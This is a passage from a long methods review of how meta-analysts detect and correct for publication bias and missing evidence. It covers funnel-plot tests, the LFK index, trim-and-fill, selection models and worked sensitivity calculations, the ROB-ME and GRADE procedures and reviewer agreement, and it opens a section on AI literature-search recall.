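People also judge funnel plots poorly by eye. Terrin, Lau and their colleagues showed researchers simulated funnel plots and asked which ones had publication bias. The researchers were right 53% of the time, close to chance. Simmonds (2015) devised two statistics that imitate visual inspection and found that both gave many false positives and missed much of the bias unless the number of studies was very large.

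Reviewers nonetheless drew firm conclusions from these plots. Lau and colleagues searched two years of the *BMJ* and found 20 systematic reviews that planned to use funnel plots or related tests to look for publication bias. Fourteen never questioned the results and typically claimed to have found or excluded bias. One review, on breastfeeding and later blood pressure, reported a significant Egger test (P = 0.033) but a non-significant rank correlation test (P = 0.186). *Publication and related bias in meta-analysis* (2000) had already shown in simulations that the rank correlation test is less powerful than the Egger test, so the disagreement is unsurprising.

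A 2026 review, *Which exercise strategies improve postpartum depression?*, still takes a P value of 0.79 from Egger's regression as a sign that its findings are robust. It also describes the test as suited to small meta-analyses, when it is poorly suited to them. Another 2026 review, *Occupational therapy improves functional recovery and reduces delirium in critically ill adults*, did not run the test because it had fewer than ten studies. An assistant that repeated each review's own verdict on publication bias would make the first look safer than the second, although neither had useful evidence about that bias.

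Lau and colleagues complained in 2006 that nobody could check these tests against a known set of unpublished studies. The antidepressant files now allow such a check, and the funnel plots failed to detect the missing studies, showing no asymmetry for any of the 12 drugs. A symmetrical plot is therefore a poor reason to grade the risk as low, and ROB-ME treats such patterns as only one of several considerations.

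### The argument over the LFK index

Because small meta-analyses are common, some statisticians have looked for a measure of asymmetry that does not depend on the number of studies. One is the LFK index, named after Luis Furuya-Kanamori. It is based on the Doi plot, where the points form a limb on either side of a peak, and it compares the areas under the two limbs. Users treat values above 1 or below −1 as a sign of asymmetry.

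Schwarzer and colleagues tested the index in simulations in 2024 and objected that its cut-off has no statistical justification and its false-alarm rate is unpredictable. In a mailing-list post, *What asymmetry test to use?*, one of them said that when studies differ a lot, he would lean towards the Thompson–Sharp test, a version of Egger's regression that allows for heterogeneity.

Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues replied that the index measures the size of the asymmetry, much as a difference in means measures the size of an effect, so critics should not judge it as a significance test. They also reran the simulations with smaller meta-analyses and no heterogeneity. These are their results for small studies with moderate publication bias:

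| Studies in the meta-analysis | False alarms, LFK | False alarms, Egger | Bias detected, LFK | Bias detected, Egger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.3% | 9.2% | 72.2% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 28.5% | 9.5% | 82.6% | 53.6% |
| 20 | 16.3% | 9.2% | 92.5% | 80.9% |
| 50 | 6.1% | 9.4% | 99.0% | 99.2% |

On the whole, the table supports the critics. In small meta-analyses, the index detects far more bias than Egger's test, but it also raises up to four times as many false alarms. Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues attribute these to random error, which is larger with few studies. That may be right, but a reader still can't tell whether a given alarm is false. With 50 studies, the index raises fewer false alarms than Egger's test but no longer detects more bias.

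If half of all five-study meta-analyses have this moderate level of bias, the figures in the table imply that a positive LFK result would raise the probability of bias from 50% to 68%, and a negative one would lower it to 30%. Egger's test would raise it to 74% or lower it to 45%. A negative LFK result is therefore better evidence against bias, and a positive Egger's result is slightly better evidence for it, but neither is close to conclusive. Heterogeneity would probably make both tests less reliable.

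### Methods that correct the estimate

Other methods estimate what the average would have been without selection. The best known is trim-and-fill, which Sue Duval and Richard Tweedie published in 2000. The analyst removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side of the funnel until the funnel is symmetrical, then calculates a new centre from the remaining studies. The analyst then puts the removed studies back, adds an imaginary mirror image of each, and averages the whole set. For example, if the new centre were 12 points, a small trial showing 20 points would be matched with an imaginary trial showing 4. The method assumes that the plot would have been symmetrical if every study had appeared, so it can add imaginary studies to balance a real difference between small and large studies.

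PET-PEESE, which Tom Stanley and Hristos Doucouliagos described in 2014, extends a line through the funnel to the point where the standard error would be zero. The first half, the precision-effect test (PET), uses the same line as Egger's regression but takes b as the corrected effect. The second half, PEESE, replaces the standard error with its square, which produces a curve that is flatter among large studies. This makes sense if large studies of a real effect are usually significant and therefore published. Analysts normally use PEESE if PET shows a significant effect, and PET otherwise.

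For the three shoulder trials, PET gives a corrected reduction of 6 points, well below the threshold for a worthwhile injection, while PEESE gives 10, which exactly meets it. Three trials are too few for either method, but the difference between the two estimates shows how much the corrected result depends on the assumed shape of a curve in a region with no data.

Selection models represent how a study's results affect its chance of being published. The common two-step model assumes that studies with significant results in the expected direction are more likely to be published than other studies. It estimates the strength of this preference and the average effect together, by finding the values that best fit the published results. Mathur (2024), in *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis*, recommends that meta-analysts report such models routinely,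 but notes that they can need many studies and that most assume the true effects are normally distributed.

The Copas model, another selection model, links publication to both the size of a study and its result. *Copas-Heckman-Type Sensitivity Analysis for Publication Bias in Rare-Event Meta-Analysis* gives the rule as

Z = β₀ + β₁ × SE + δ

A study is published if Z is above zero. The parameters β₀ and β₁ set how the chance of publication varies with the standard error, and δ is a random term. The bias depends on ρ, the correlation between δ and the random error in the study's result. If ρ is zero, results don't influence publication. Otherwise, the published studies tend to err in one direction.

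Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) combines several models, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one. These include selection models, PET, PEESE and models with no publication bias, and the analyst gives each a prior probability. The software then raises the probability of the models that predicted the data well, lowers that of the others, and averages the models' estimates, weighted by the updated probabilities. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (2025) shows how to do this from a menu, using an example in which adjusting for publication bias made no meaningful difference.

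These methods can disagree sharply. *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analyses* (Mathur and VanderWeele, 2020) discusses a meta-analysis of 15 studies that found a small positive correlation (0.12) between optimism and diet quality. Trim-and-fill left the correlation unchanged, while a selection model changed it to −0.11. An assistant that ran only one method could report either that the finding was secure or that it had the wrong sign.

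### Which corrections work in simulations

In a simulation, statisticians generate studies from a known true effect, delete some by a known rule, and see how well each method recovers the truth. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) point out in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* that the inventors of a method often design the simulation that introduces it, and so have a reason to choose conditions that favour it. The LFK exchange fits this description, since the index looked different under each side's settings.

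In 2019 Evan Carter and colleagues published one of the rare comparisons by researchers without a new method to promote. They simulated data typical of psychology and found that no method consistently beat the others. They advised meta-analysts to report several methods and explain how their conclusion would change across the conditions they considered plausible. Two years later Hong and Reed combined the simulated conditions from that study and three others, and released their materials for other researchers to add to.

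Bartoš and colleagues rebuilt this collection as a public benchmark and added newer methods. Almost all the methods, including those that correct for bias, very often reported a significant effect when the true effect was zero. Significant results were nearly as likely without a real effect as with one, so they were less informative than non-significant results. An assistant should therefore give little weight to a report that an effect "remained significant after correction", but should take it seriously if the effect disappears.

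RoBMA was the only exception. Bartoš helped to develop it, though the benchmark's simulated conditions predate it. Mathur reports that RoBMA can do worse than no correction when researchers also P-hack (try several analyses until one gives the result they want). Her own method did well in her simulations of more than 80 scenarios, so the same caution applies to her evidence.

Correction works much better if the analyst knows how strong the selection was. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) simulated 81 scenarios and gave more weight to the kinds of study that were less likely to appear, which removed most of the upward bias. Without this weighting, under strong selection, intervals that should have contained the replication result 95% of the time did so less than 85% of the time. The weights were exactly equal when there was no selection, which suggests that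 the simulation supplied the true selection strength, a number real reviewers don't have.

### How much selection would change the conclusion

Mathur and VanderWeele therefore treat the strength of selection as unknown and calculate results for a range of values. They call a study affirmative if its effect is statistically significant and in the expected direction, and non-affirmative otherwise. They suppose that affirmative studies are η times as likely to be published as non-affirmative ones. If η is 4, each published non-affirmative study has to represent three others that were never published, so it should count four times as much in the average. Pollsters make the same adjustment when some groups are less likely to answer a survey.

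If all the studies estimate the same effect, the corrected average is

corrected effect = (η × y_N + y_A) ÷ (η × v_N + v_A)

Here v_A and v_N are the total weights of the affirmative and non-affirmative studies, where each study's weight is 1/SE², as in an ordinary meta-analysis. The terms y_A and y_N are each group's total weight multiplied by its average effect.

Take an invented meta-analysis in which the affirmative studies hold 60% of the weight and average 0.40, while the others hold 40% and average 0.05. Only the proportions matter, so v_A is 0.6, v_N is 0.4, y_A is 0.24 and y_N is 0.02. The ordinary average is 0.26. If η is 4, the corrected effect is

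(4 × 0.02 + 0.24) ÷ (4 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.32 ÷ 2.2 = 0.145

Now suppose that the people who will use the result decided beforehand that an effect below 0.10 is too small to matter. Rearranging the formula gives the value of η at which the average falls to a threshold q:

η = (v_A × q − y_A) ÷ (y_N − v_N × q) = (0.06 − 0.24) ÷ (0.02 − 0.04) = 9

The conclusion would change only if affirmative studies were more than nine times as likely to appear as the others (η > 9). In the worst case, where η is infinite, the corrected effect is the average of the non-affirmative studies, 0.05, so no amount of this kind of selection could reduce the effect to zero.

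To judge whether a ratio of nine is realistic, a reader can compare it with the ratios Mathur and VanderWeele estimated in 58 meta-analyses, each with at least 40 studies. The average was only 1.17. To show how strong selection can plausibly get, they also estimated the 95th percentile, which only one meta-analysis in 20 would exceed. The table applies their percentile estimates to the invented example.

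| Ratio (η) | Where the ratio comes from | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No selection | 0.26 |
| 1.62 | 95th percentile, top medical journals | 0.22 |
| 3.51 | 95th percentile, all 58 meta-analyses | 0.15 |
| 4.84 | 95th percentile, top psychology journals | 0.13 |
| 9 | Ratio that reaches the threshold | 0.10 |
| 9.94 | 95th percentile, Metalab (developmental psychology) | 0.096 |
| Infinite | Worst case | 0.05 |

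By these benchmarks the conclusion would be fairly safe in medicine and less so in developmental psychology. But the benchmarks may not suit an AI assistant. Mathur and VanderWeele had expected stronger selection, and they tentatively suggest it was weaker because meta-analysts find results that papers report but don't emphasise. An assistant that reads only abstracts would miss many of these results. Briggs and colleagues estimated a ratio between ten and a hundred for the abstracts of political science articles. A ratio that high would put the invented effect below its threshold.

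An assistant could also check trial registers. If every affirmative study were published, a ratio of nine would mean eight unpublished non-affirmative studies for each published one, so a meta-analysis with ten published non-affirmative trials would be missing 80. In a field where investigators register nearly all their trials, the assistant could see whether close to 80 unpublished trials exist.

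This calculation suits a missing-evidence grade better than a test for asymmetry because its result relates directly to the threshold. Egger's test measures whether the results of small and large studies differ, which they can do even when the conclusion is secure, and they can also agree when it is fragile.

In a meta-analysis of a class of cancer drugs, the reviewers reported "no significant publication bias" because Egger's test gave a P value of 0.23. Their hazard ratio was 0.79, meaning that the cancer progressed or patients died at 79% of the rate in the comparison group. Mathur and VanderWeele found that this would weaken to 0.90 if affirmative results were only two or three times as likely to appear as non-affirmative ones, depending on the model. The funnel plot looked symmetrical because the non-affirmative trials, which showed almost no benefit on average, were not noticeably smaller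 than the others.

In other cases the calculation is reassuring. Mathur and VanderWeele examined a disputed meta-analysis that linked violent video games to aggressive behaviour, with a correlation of about 0.15. Under their model, no degree of selection could remove the link, and reducing the correlation to 0.10 would require affirmative results to be at least 11 times as likely to be published as other results. Mathur also reanalysed 99 trials that compared conventional lumbar puncture needles with atraumatic ones, whose tips are shaped to do less damage. The atraumatic needles halved the risk of headache in the full analysis and reduced it by 29% in the worst case.

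Even the worst-case estimate is informative fairly often. Mathur reports that it had the same direction as the ordinary average in 66% of meta-analyses sampled across several disciplines, though its confidence interval excluded zero in only 25%. The effect can still shrink considerably. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* applied the method to 13 psychology meta-analyses that had found larger effects than later multi-laboratory replications. The average effect fell from 0.39 in the ordinary analyses to 0.17 in the worst case.

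The method is already used alongside the older tests, for example in *Optimal dosage and effectiveness of imagery practice on athletes' mental health*. But it assumes that selection depends on whether a study is affirmative, and that among non-affirmative studies, larger effects are no more likely to appear than smaller ones. It also gives imprecise estimates when there are few non-affirmative studies. The optimism meta-analysis had only two, and its worst-case correlation could have been almost anything, from −0.95 to 0.92.

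The method cannot be used if every published study is affirmative, as with vilazodone, whose two published trials were both positive. An assistant should not treat the lack of a result as reassurance, because severe selection can leave only affirmative studies in print.

To turn a ratio of nine into a grade, someone also has to judge how likely such strong selection is for the question being studied, because the ratio is not a probability. Most of the evidence for that judgement is outside the meta-analysis, in registers, protocols and the sponsors' record of reporting.

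## How reviewers grade the risk by judgement, with ROB-ME and GRADE

Systematic reviewers already judge how much evidence is missing and whether it matters by answering set questions about registers, protocols, sponsors and searches, then choosing a verbal rating. The most thorough procedure is ROB-ME, the tool for judging the risk of bias due to missing evidence. GRADE, the system for rating the certainty of evidence, has a shorter one. An AI assistant could follow either. However, two teams that apply ROB-ME to the same meta-analysis often disagree, and a biased estimate does not always mean a wrong conclusion.

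### From single trials to the whole meta-analysis

Cochrane's original tool for assessing trials had reviewers rate selective reporting for each trial. Drawing on a 2016 study of Cochrane reviews by Matthew Page and Julian Higgins, Page and colleagues report that reviewers rated many trials at high risk but seldom acknowledged that the meta-analysis might be biased as a result. Reviewers had no guidance on how to use ratings of individual trials to judge the average across trials.

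ROB-ME builds on ORBIT (Outcome Reporting Bias In Trials), a project that found selective reporting could be inflating many Cochrane results. ORBIT's researchers devised a matrix for recording which trials lacked a result for which outcome. ROB-ME keeps the matrix and adds questions about whether the missing results matter to the meta-analysis. It also covers studies that nobody has identified, which reviewers previously had to consider separately. The developers planned ROB-ME at a meeting of 17 specialists in 2017 and revised the wording after comments from 12 systematic reviewers, six of whom had tried it on their own meta-analysis.

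### The four steps of ROB-ME

Page and colleagues recommend that at least two reviewers complete the assessment separately and then settle their differences.

In step 1, reviewers choose and define the meta-analyses when they write their protocol. They usually pick the outcomes that matter most for decisions, and they specify which studies and results are eligible. This definition determines what counts as missing. Suppose a trial measured depression on three scales but reported only one. If the reviewers accept only one of the unreported scales, the trial's result is missing. If they accept any scale, they have a result, but the investigators may have chosen to report that scale because its result looked best.

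**Step 2 is to record which results are missing.** The matrix has a row for each study and a column for each meta-analysis. To fill it in, reviewers compare what the investigators reported with what they had planned to measure, according to the register entry, protocol or analysis plan. If no plan is available, reviewers compare the article's methods section with its results. When investigators supply a missing result on request, reviewers mark it as available.

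For each gap, the reviewers also consider why the result is missing. A 2015 arthritis trial with no result for swollen joints would be suspicious, because specialists had recommended since 1994 that every such trial measure them. A trial is also suspicious if its investigators planned to report heart attacks, strokes and hypertension separately but published only a combined figure that was statistically significant. But the reason can be innocent. For example, investigators may report a median, which a meta-analysis can't use, because their data were skewed.

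**In step 3, reviewers consider studies that nobody has identified.** *Introducing ROB-ME* (Page, Higgins and Sterne, 2024) lists three reasons for extra concern: researchers in the field do not register all their studies, the reviewers searched no registers, or the search could find only studies that reported a particular outcome. An AI assistant could easily limit its search to an outcome by accident. If it turns "Do steroid injections reduce shoulder pain?" into a query containing the word "pain", it may miss trials whose reports don't mention pain.

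Reviewers can avoid the problem of unidentified studies by including only studies registered in advance. But as Cochrane (2021) notes in its training slides, such studies can still have missing results, so reviewers still need the matrix.

**Step 4: answer eight questions about each meta-analysis.** The first four concern known missing results and the last four concern suspected missing studies or results:

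1. Does any identified study lack an eligible result, probably because of that result's P value, size or direction?
2. If so, would including the omitted results notably change the average?
3. Is there any identified study for which it is unclear whether an eligible result exists?
4. If so, would including those possible results notably change the average?
5. Do the circumstances suggest that other studies escaped the search because of their results?
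6. If so, did those studies probably produce eligible results?
7. Does the pattern of available results suggest that systematically different ones are missing?
8. Do sensitivity analyses suggest that missing results have biased the average?

The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, no information and not applicable. "Yes" always indicates a higher risk. "Yes" and "probably yes" have the same effect on the judgement, but reviewers normally answer "yes" only when they have firm evidence. They consider funnel plots and selection models only in questions 7 and 8.

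An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed judgement, which the reviewers can override. "Low risk of bias" means missing evidence is unlikely to have biased the result, and "high risk of bias" means it probably has. "Some concerns" means the reviewers are too uncertain to choose either. A meta-analysis can be at high risk even when the matrix shows no suspicious gaps, for instance because the search could find only studies that reported a particular outcome.

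Page and colleagues expect the work on known missing results to take the most time and to be the most useful. Reviewers can estimate how much a known trial of 200 people would have changed the average, but they can't do the same for an unknown number of unknown trials. If investigators have selectively withheld results from a large share of the identified studies, the remaining questions are unlikely to change the judgement. Those questions matter more when few of the studies have public protocols, because reviewers have little to compare the reported results with.

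### An example from lung surgery

Page, Higgins and Sterne apply the tool to a published meta-analysis of exercise training before surgery for lung cancer. Its ten trials had 617 participants, and those who exercised had 42% fewer complications after surgery than those given usual care (risk ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75).

Two more eligible trials had no usable result for complications. One did not report complications, and the other listed them in its protocol but left them out of a conference abstract. In both trials, every result the investigators reported was statistically significant. Page and colleagues therefore answer "yes" to the question about withheld results, and "probably yes" to whether including them would notably change the average.

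They are also concerned about unidentified trials. Researchers in this field do not register every trial, and the reviewers had not searched any trial registers. Surgical trials commonly measure complications, so any missing trials probably had relevant results. The funnel plot was slightly asymmetrical, with a gap where non-significant results would be. Overall, they judge the risk of bias to be high.

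Page and colleagues answer "no" to the question about sensitivity analyses because nobody had performed any. That seems too generous, since "no" counts towards a lower risk. "No information" or "not applicable" would be better. The answer made no difference here, but an AI assistant that answered the same way would be treating a check it had not done as one the meta-analysis had passed.

### Calculating the effect of known missing results

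Page and colleagues do not say how large a "notable" change has to be, but a simple calculation can show whether the omitted results could change the conclusion.

Let W be the total weight of the reported studies and y their average effect, and let w be the total weight of the missing results and m their average. If all the studies estimate the same effect, then

new average = (W × y + w × m) ÷ (W + w)

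The invented meta-analysis from the previous section has an average effect of 0.26, and an effect below the threshold of 0.10 is too small to matter. In this example, the reported trials have a total weight of 100, and a register lists two completed trials with no results, which would add a weight of 50. If the effects are standardised mean differences, a trial's weight is roughly its number of participants divided by four, so the reported trials have about 400 participants and the missing ones about 200. A missing trial that stopped early would have less weight than if it had reached its planned size.

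If the two missing trials found no effect on average, the new average is

(100 × 0.26 + 50 × 0) ÷ 150 = 0.17

The estimate has fallen by a third, which most reviewers would probably call notable, but it is still above 0.10. To find how bad the missing results would have to be to change the conclusion, set the new average equal to the threshold, q, and solve for m:

m = q − (W ÷ w) × (y − q) = 0.10 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.22

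The conclusion changes only if the two trials found harm, with an average effect below −0.22. Even if the treatment does nothing, two trials of this size would average below −0.22 by chance only about 6% of the time. The probability would be higher if the investigators had withheld the results because they were unfavourable.

A reviewer could therefore reasonably judge this meta-analysis to be at high risk of bias under ROB-ME while the conclusion faced little risk from the two missing trials. The more evidence is missing, the less extreme it has to be:

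| Weight of missing results | Share of all the evidence | New average if they found no effect | Missing average at which the conclusion changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 0.17 | Below −0.22 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.13 | Below −0.06 |
| 160 | 62% | 0.10 | Below 0 |
| 300 | 75% | 0.07 | Below 0.05 |

In the last row, the share of missing evidence is about the same as for reboxetine. The conclusion would change even if the missing trials found a small benefit.

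A change can also cross the threshold even though few reviewers would call it notable. If the reported average were 0.11, missing trials with a weight of 20 and no effect would lower it only to 0.09, which is below the threshold.

In the lung surgery example, suppose patients and surgeons would want exercise to prevent at least 20% of complications. If the two missing trials were of average size for this meta-analysis and found no effect, the estimated reduction would shrink from 42% to about 36%. It would fall below 20% only if trials that found no effect had about 1.4 times the combined weight of the ten included trials. Two trials are unlikely to be that large, so the known missing results probably would not change the conclusion. The unsearched registers are a bigger worry, because nobody knows how many other trials they list.

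Known missing results also make a conclusion more vulnerable to suspected missing studies. In the invented example, the published non-affirmative studies averaged 0.05. Unidentified studies with the same average would need a total weight of 320 to lower the reported average to the threshold. If the two registered trials found no effect, a weight of 220 would be enough.

These figures assume a fixed-effect model. Small missing trials could matter more in a random-effects model.

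### Where ROB-ME does not apply

ROB-ME is for meta-analyses that compare two interventions, such as a drug and a placebo, and it works best for randomised trials. Reviewers can also use it for non-randomised studies of interventions, but these seldom have public protocols, and it is unclear whether tests for funnel plot asymmetry work for them. The developers plan to adapt the tool to other kinds of synthesis that produce a single estimate, such as the median effect across studies. Many questions people ask an AI assistant, such as how common a condition is, are not about interventions.

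ROB-ME also does not cover results that investigators reported because they were the most favourable of several. Reviewers assess that problem with RoB 2 for randomised trials and ROBINS-I for non-randomised studies. ROB-ME concerns only the average effect, so it does not cover other distortions. For example, missing results can make studies seem to agree more than they do, which can alter the width of the confidence interval.

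*ROB-MEN* (Chiocchia, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2021) is a separate tool for network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once. If some trials compare drug A with drug B and others compare B with C, a network meta-analysis can estimate how A compares with C. A missing trial of A against B can then bias that estimate. Reviewers using ROB-MEN judge every possible pair of treatments, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. T treatments form T(T − 1)/2 pairs, so the paper's network of 18 antidepressants has 153.

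For each pair, the reviewers record either that they detected no bias or that they suspect bias favouring a particular treatment. Software then calculates how much of each estimate comes from the suspect comparisons. The reviewers combine that share with any evidence of small-study effects to reach one of ROB-ME's three judgements.

### Publication bias in GRADE

Under GRADE, a body of randomised trials starts with a high certainty rating, and reviewers lower it if they find serious problems, such as publication bias. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out a simplified version of the procedure in *Core GRADE 4* and acknowledge that reviewers are "guessing at the presence of something that one cannot document".

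They describe three situations that can justify a lower rating. The clearest is when reviewers know that eligible studies exist but can't get their results, and those studies are large enough to change the overall estimate substantially. The calculation above would help with this decision. Reviewers may also lower the rating if a funnel plot or a statistical test suggests that studies are missing, preferably when the meta-analysis includes at least ten studies.

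The remaining warning sign is a set of small studies, most or all run by industry sponsors. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of flavonoids for haemorrhoids. A systematic review found large reductions in bleeding and pain, but all 11 studies had industry sponsors and only 40 to 234 participants each. Reviewers can consider lowering the rating in such a case even if they have found no unpublished studies.

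Industry is singled out because a company can profit from hiding an unfavourable trial, as the antidepressant files showed. Guyatt and colleagues also cite a study of 400 registered trials in which 118 had no public results after four years, and in which commercially funded trials were less likely than others to be published, or took longer. But the Basel group found that companies left a much smaller share of their trials unreported than other sponsors did. Industry funding is therefore better evidence of a motive to hide bad results than of a large number of missing trials. An assistant should not grade the risk as low just because universities ran all the trials in a meta-analysis.

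Guyatt and colleagues also discuss evidence that a search could have found but didn't. In one review of a type of drug for chronic hives, 24 of the 34 relevant trials were in Chinese. Guyatt and colleagues still do not think reviewers need to search Chinese databases, registers and regulators' files for every question, because such searches usually find little. That argument is weaker for an AI assistant, which can search some of these sources with much less effort than a human team.

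Reviewers using Core GRADE describe publication bias as either "undetected", which is the usual finding, or "strongly suspected", in which case they lower the rating. "Undetected" can apply both when every registered trial in a field has reported its results and when the reviewers had no good way to look for missing trials, so a reader who sees only the label cannot tell which is true.

Page and colleagues suggest that a ROB-ME judgement could contribute to a GRADE rating, but as of 2023 they had not yet worked out how. Low risk corresponds naturally to "undetected" in GRADE, and high risk to "strongly suspected". "Some concerns", which reviewers choose very often, has no obvious equivalent.

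### Whether reviewers agree

Kanukula, McKenzie and colleagues (2023), in *Variation observed in consensus judgments between pairs of reviewers*, tested ROB-ME on 42 published meta-analyses about food and health as part of the ROBUST project. They divided eight assessors into four pairs. Two pairs assessed each meta-analysis without knowing each other's answers, and the members of each pair discussed their differences before giving a joint judgement.

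| Judgements by the two pairs | Meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Both low risk | 1 |
| Both some concerns | 9 |
| Both high risk | 8 |
| Some concerns and high risk | 18 |
| Low risk and some concerns | 3 |
| Low risk and high risk | 3 |

The pairs agreed on 18 of the 42 meta-analyses (43%). If they had given the same mix of judgements at random, they would have agreed on about 42%.

Kanukula and colleagues also report a more favourable figure of 76%, which counts neighbouring judgements, such as some concerns and high risk, as two-thirds in agreement. After correcting for chance with Gwet's agreement coefficient, they get 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. But random judgements in the same proportions would have scored about 75% with the same partial credit, and the coefficient assumes less agreement by chance than that. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for the coefficient runs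 from 0.14 to 0.80, so the true level of agreement could be much higher or lower.

The results also show that agreement on whether to lower a GRADE rating depends on which ROB-ME judgements lead reviewers to lower it. If reviewers lowered the certainty only for meta-analyses they judged high-risk, the two pairs would have made the same decision in only 21 of the 42 cases. If they also lowered it for "some concerns", they would have agreed in 36 cases. But in 35 of those, both pairs would have lowered the rating, so the lower rating would do little to show which meta-analyses are the most vulnerable.

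The pairs agreed least, 52% of the time, on whether the pattern of results suggested missing evidence. They judged this from contour-enhanced funnel plots, 40% of which contained five or fewer studies. Sometimes one pair read a plot as evidence of missing results and the other said it had too few studies to show anything. The more cautious pair was right, because these plots are unreliable with fewer than ten studies. A firm rule against interpreting plots that small would probably remove much of this disagreement.

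In contrast, every pair answered "yes" for every meta-analysis when asked whether circumstances suggested that other studies were missing. Agreement was perfect, but a question that always gets the same answer cannot distinguish fragile conclusions from sturdy ones.

Experienced reviewers might do better. Six of the eight assessors were master's or doctoral students, and only two had worked in nutrition research. They had a detailed manual and instructional videos, but no training workshop. Most of the meta-analyses covered only non-randomised studies, for which the tool is less well suited. The assessors were also judging other people's meta-analyses, as an AI assistant summarising published reviews would be. Reviewers who have spent months on their own meta-analysis should know its studies better. The test was easier than ordinary use in one respect, because the research team had already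 found the reports and looked for the protocols, so teams that did their own searching might disagree more.

Reviewers also disagree when they use other tools. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues, 2014) compared the two groups' ratings of 109 physical therapy trials, made with Cochrane's original tool. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.02 for the overall ratings. It was 0.62 for whether investigators had generated the random sequence properly, which is a more factual question.

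One section of ROBIS, a tool for judging whole reviews, includes a question on whether the findings are robust, for example according to a funnel plot. *A comparison of two assessment tools used in overviews of systematic reviews* (2021) reported a chance-corrected agreement of 0.17 on that section.

Guidance and training may help assessors agree. *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* (2024) cites a study in which agreement on ROBINS-I improved after assessors received both.

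Kanukula and colleagues do not report how long the assessments took, but there are figures for related tools. Assessing one study with ROBINS-I can take up to seven hours at first and three hours with practice. The median time to assess a whole review with ROBIS was 64 minutes in *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews* (2025), when assessors used that tool first. ROB-ME probably takes longer than that for a review with many trials, because reviewers have to compare each trial's plans with its reports. Much of this work is searching and matching, which an AI assistant could most plausibly speed up.

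### ROB-ME in published reviews

In *Exploring the impact of physical exercise regimens on health-related quality of life*, Färnqvist, Mälberg and colleagues (2025) reviewed three trials of exercise after surgery for oesophageal or stomach cancer. The trials covered 284 patients, and the review found a difference in quality of life of less than one point on a 100-point scale. The reviewers looked hard for missing evidence. They searched two trial registers, asked investigators about registered trials that might be unpublished, and wrote to ten experts. They also obtained figures missing from one published trial and included unpublished data from a trial of their own.

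The reviewers had excluded one study of 23 patients, which found a benefit from exercise, because it was not in English. When they added it to the meta-analysis, the overall effect was still not significant. This directly tests whether the excluded study would change the conclusion, in a way any reader can follow.

They used ROB-ME less carefully. They describe it partly as a substitute for funnel plots when a meta-analysis has fewer than ten studies, although it covers much more. They also give reasons for thinking that nothing important is missing, but never say in the main text whether their overall judgement was low risk, some concerns or high risk.

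Hansen, Carlander and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment of Xerostomia with Mesenchymal Stem Cells*, reviewed trials of stem cell injections for dry mouth and rated all five of their meta-analyses at low risk of bias due to missing evidence. These clear judgements are hard to justify, because the reviewers searched neither ClinicalTrials.gov nor the grey literature and added the ROB-ME assessment after planning the main analysis. They explain that register entries would only have helped them list future trials. But a register can also list completed trials that remain unpublished, and those are the trials that matter for this judgement.

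In the reviewers' favour, all the trials in the meta-analyses followed published protocols, which makes an omitted outcome easier to notice. Several of the reviewers had also run some of the trials, so they knew that evidence well. But neither fact rules out an unpublished trial by other researchers, so "Some concerns" would have been a safer judgement.

### Subjective grades and written reasons

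ROB-ME's judgements are subjective, because reviewers have to decide what is "notable" and what is "probable" without any fixed standard. ROB-MEN has the same problem. Chiocchia, Holloway and Salanti (2023), in *Semi-automated assessment of the risk of bias due to missing evidence*, acknowledge that users must decide how large a contribution from suspect comparisons is "substantial", and ask only that they apply the same standard throughout. The ROBUST results suggest that this subjectivity is a serious weakness, because a reader's impression of a meta-analysis could depend on which pair of reviewers assessed it.

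Defenders of the tool can reply that reviewers write down their reasons. Page and colleagues ask reviewers to publish a short justification with each judgement, and encourage them to put the full matrix and all the answers in a supplement. In the stem cell review, for example, Hansen and colleagues say which sources they left out, so a reader can reject the low-risk judgement without repeating the review.

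This reply is only partly convincing, because a reader has to know that unsearched registers matter and connect the methods section with a judgement several pages later. Page and colleagues also recommend publishing only the answers that the reviewers finally agreed on, which hides any initial disagreement. It would be more informative to report, for example, that one reviewer first chose "high risk" and the other "some concerns", and why.

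Written reasons don't make a judgement accurate either. Two pairs of reviewers can give sensible reasons for opposite readings of the same funnel plot. Kanukula and colleagues measured whether the pairs agreed, not which pair was right. Researchers could check accuracy by comparing the judgements with recovered results, such as the antidepressant files.

Reviewers could still reduce the subjective part. Two of them might disagree about whether a fall from 0.26 to 0.17 is notable, but if they accept the same weights, model and threshold, they must agree that the missing trials would have to average less than −0.22 to change the conclusion. They would still have to judge how likely such results are and how many other trials might exist. They could state that judgement as a probability, which, unlike a rating of "some concerns", other people could later check against the results.

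## Tests of how AI assistants handle absent evidence

Most published tests of AI research assistants measure related skills, such as how many known studies a tool finds or whether a model reaches the same conclusion as human reviewers. These tests show how assistants lose evidence and how little they report about it, but not whether an assistant can tell when missing evidence could change its conclusion. Many of the tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, which are much less capable than those available in late 2026.

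### How many known studies AI searches find

*Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026), a presentation to the US National Academies, summarised 18 studies that compared 22 AI search tools with search strategies developed by people. Median recall, the share of relevant studies that a tool found, was 17%, with a range of 0% to 97%. Median precision, the share of retrieved records that were relevant, was 7%.

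Low precision does little harm because screening can remove irrelevant records. *LUMEN* (Huang and Lin, 2026) describes a pipeline that screened 3,756 records on antidepressants for older people and ended up with 16 studies. Low recall is more serious because no later step can restore a study that the search missed.

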